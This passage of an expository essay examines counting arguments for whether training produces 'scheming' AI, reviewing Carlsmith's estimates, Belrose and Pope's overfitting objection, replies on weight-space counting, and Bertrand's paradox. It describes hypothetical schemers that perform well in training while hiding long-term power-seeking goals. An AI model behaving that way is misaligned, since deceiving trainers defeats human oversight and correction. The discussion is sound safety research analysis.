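Campbell's critics had raised a similar objection about people. The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 1980 that scientists form hypotheses to solve particular problems, so their ideas are more likely to be useful than random mutations are. Stein and Lipton replied that earlier, blinder trials produced the guidelines scientists use to form such hypotheses. This reply works for the coin-tossing generator, because its preference was in place before it received any labels.

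Campbell's answer does not explain the direction of a gradient step. In the network with one weight, the slope was −16, so training raised the weight. If the correct answer had been −6 instead of 6, the slope would have been +32 and training would have lowered it. The rule and the starting weight are the same in both cases, and so is whatever earlier selection contributed to them. The difference in direction comes entirely from a calculation on the new example. Campbell divided success between old knowledge and blind trials, which leaves out conclusions drawn from new evidence. He may be right about where gradient descent came from, but its steps are not blind.

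### Counting arguments about AI risk

The random-search view also appears in arguments about whether training will give advanced AI dangerous goals. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines whether AI systems might be "schemers", which do well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. One of the main reasons to expect schemers is a counting argument, which he sets out roughly as follows.

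Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins in a game. A model that isn't a schemer will score highly only if it wants the coins, something that almost always goes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips, as long as it thinks doing well in training will help it pursue that goal later. So more possible schemers than possible non-schemers would get high reward, and, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

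As in the search with three yes/no inputs, the candidates all fit the data and differ only in cases the data do not cover. The result depends on how likely the learner is to choose each one, but the counting argument replaces those probabilities with a count of candidates.

The step from "there are more schemers" to "training will probably produce one" introduces the claim about outcomes. Carlsmith himself writes that, on the most natural reading, this step assumes that SGD mimics a uniform distribution over the individual models with high reward, and he doubts that this is a good approximation. He compares it to predicting where Bob will eat. There may be ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, those numbers are a poor guide to his choice. Carlsmith also mentions an old joke argument that nobody can build a car, because almost no arrangement of car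 parts is a car.

Carlsmith therefore relies more on a looser version, the "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a specific reason to think that training avoids them. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model that understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than people. This figure also reflects arguments that do not rely on counting.

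#### The comparison with overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction about overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do anything on unseen cases. If the counting argument were sound, training would nearly always produce networks that overfit, but it usually doesn't.

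Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers (counting those that start with zeros) and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^(430 million) functions from pairs to sums. The examples rule out most of these functions, but the number left still has about 430 million digits. Belrose and Pope report that only a tiny share of the remaining functions give the right sum for more than half of the other pairs, too small a share for standard software to calculate. Calculated with logarithms, it is about one in 10^(185 million), yet the trained network generalised.

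The comparison with overfitting refutes any counting argument that treats all functions as equally likely. But the claim about outcomes concerns random *weights*, a point that Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and others made in reply to Belrose and Pope. Simple functions correspond to more settings of the weights, so counting settings predicts that networks generalise. The comparison therefore does not refute a counting argument about weights.

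Once goals are weighted, however, the number of possible goals no longer determines which kind is more likely. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals, or about 10³⁰, for every other goal. In the network with seven yes/no inputs, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that the probabilities of different functions span 39 orders of magnitude, so a single function at the top of that range would outweigh 10³⁰ functions at the bottom. Even a very small network therefore has a bias strong enough to reverse a ratio as large as 2¹⁰⁰. This doesn't show that non-schemers are more probable, because the estimate is for functions of seven bits and not for goals.

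One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that counting settings favours schemers. In the commenter's analogy, part of a network works like a line of text that begins with "The goal is". To specify helpfulness, training has to set the characters that follow. If any goal will do, as it will for a schemer, those characters can stay as they were at the start, so more settings count as a success. Buzaglo and colleagues reasoned in the same way about short programs.

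The reply depends on the network having a separate place for a goal, and on the rest of the network serving any goal put there. Belrose and Pope think this unlikely because it would be inefficient for the network to keep information that is useless for its current goal but might be useful for another. The reply also leaves out the extra calculation that a schemer has to do, since it must work out how to behave in training instead of simply doing the task. Carlsmith suspects that this extra calculation outweighs any advantage of simpler goals. Nobody knows how to measure how much of the space of weights schemers occupy.

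Even an explicit goal inside a system might be a poor guide to its behaviour. Belrose and Pope describe a hospital planner in which a language model proposes *N* plans for an operation, and a second network picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. This is random search in the strict sense. They expect that a very large *N* would produce odd plans that happen to exploit flaws in the second network, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than cunning schemes to avoid lawsuits. The planner's behaviour depends on which plans the language model proposes as well as how the second network rates them, so the second network's goal is not enough to predict it. This is only a thought experiment, though, and a language model that often proposed cunning schemes could give a different result.

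#### What to count

A deeper objection is to counting possibilities without knowing how one is chosen. Under the principle of indifference, we give all possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) explains the trouble with this principle through Bertrand's paradox, which involves a random chord (a straight line between two points on a circle). An equilateral triangle fits inside the circle with its corners on the edge, and the puzzle is to find the probability that the chord is longer than the triangle's sides.

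The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method treats a different quantity as uniform, and nothing in the question favours one of them. Similarly, our conclusions about an AI system depend on whether we spread our uncertainty evenly over its possible goals, its behaviours or its weights.

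The paradox has a solution for an untrained network, because a programmer has specified exactly how to draw the starting weights. Training then determines the final weights. If trained networks were distributed like random draws that fit the data, counting weight settings would give the right probabilities. The sampling experiments found that this roughly holds in some cases and clearly fails in others, but they all used tasks far simpler than any that involve long-term goals. Post-training also starts from a pretrained model, so the relevant weight settings are those near that model, not the whole space.

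Some defenders accept most of this and still see a use for counting. A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* treats the count as a starting estimate that evidence about pretraining and post-training can change a great deal. The post's author replies that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps very few would produce legs, but natural selection produced legs anyway because they were useful. An outcome that makes up a tiny share of the possibilities can therefore still occur if the selection process favours it, but it is uncertain whether training favours the goals we want.

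In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares such arguments to the creationist argument that evolution could not have found working proteins because almost none of the possible proteins work. The comparison is fair to anyone who argues only that good goals are rare among all possible goals, but less fair to Carlsmith, who grants that training will find models with high reward and counts only among those. Natural selection can find a working protein because the protein affects survival, whereas a schemer and an honest model can receive the same reward.

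This difference also limits how far we can generalise from successes in correcting a model's goals. The discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay includes a video-game experiment in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games was enough to correct this, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted those games. This is good evidence that training does not pick uniformly among the goals that fit. But the correction worked because the wrong goal lowered the agent's reward once the coin had moved. A successful schemer would behave well in every training game, so more games of the same kind would not reveal it.

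Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of counting does not justify so low a figure, because rejecting the principle of indifference removes one reason to expect schemers without giving a reason to expect anything else. For that, they rely on brief remarks about inductive bias. One is that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on noticing a subtle cue. Small random networks do have this bias, but training can overcome it when doing so improves performance, since language models routinely give very different answers when a single word of a question changes.

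Carlsmith also makes arguments about the path training takes, which don't depend on the claim about outcomes. For example, once a model understands that it is in training, the smallest change that earns full reward might be to give it a schemer's goal, because such goals are so varied that one of them may be close to the goal it already has. This argument requires SGD to reach the schemer's goal through small steps that each improve performance. SGD might not be able to, since a half-formed plan to deceive may earn no extra reward, just as a partly correct guess at a parity earns none. Also, by the time the model understands that it is in training, its goal will usually be close to a harmless one that also earns full reward. To judge which goal is closer, we would need to know how SGD changes a model's goals step by step, which we can't learn by counting the models that fit.
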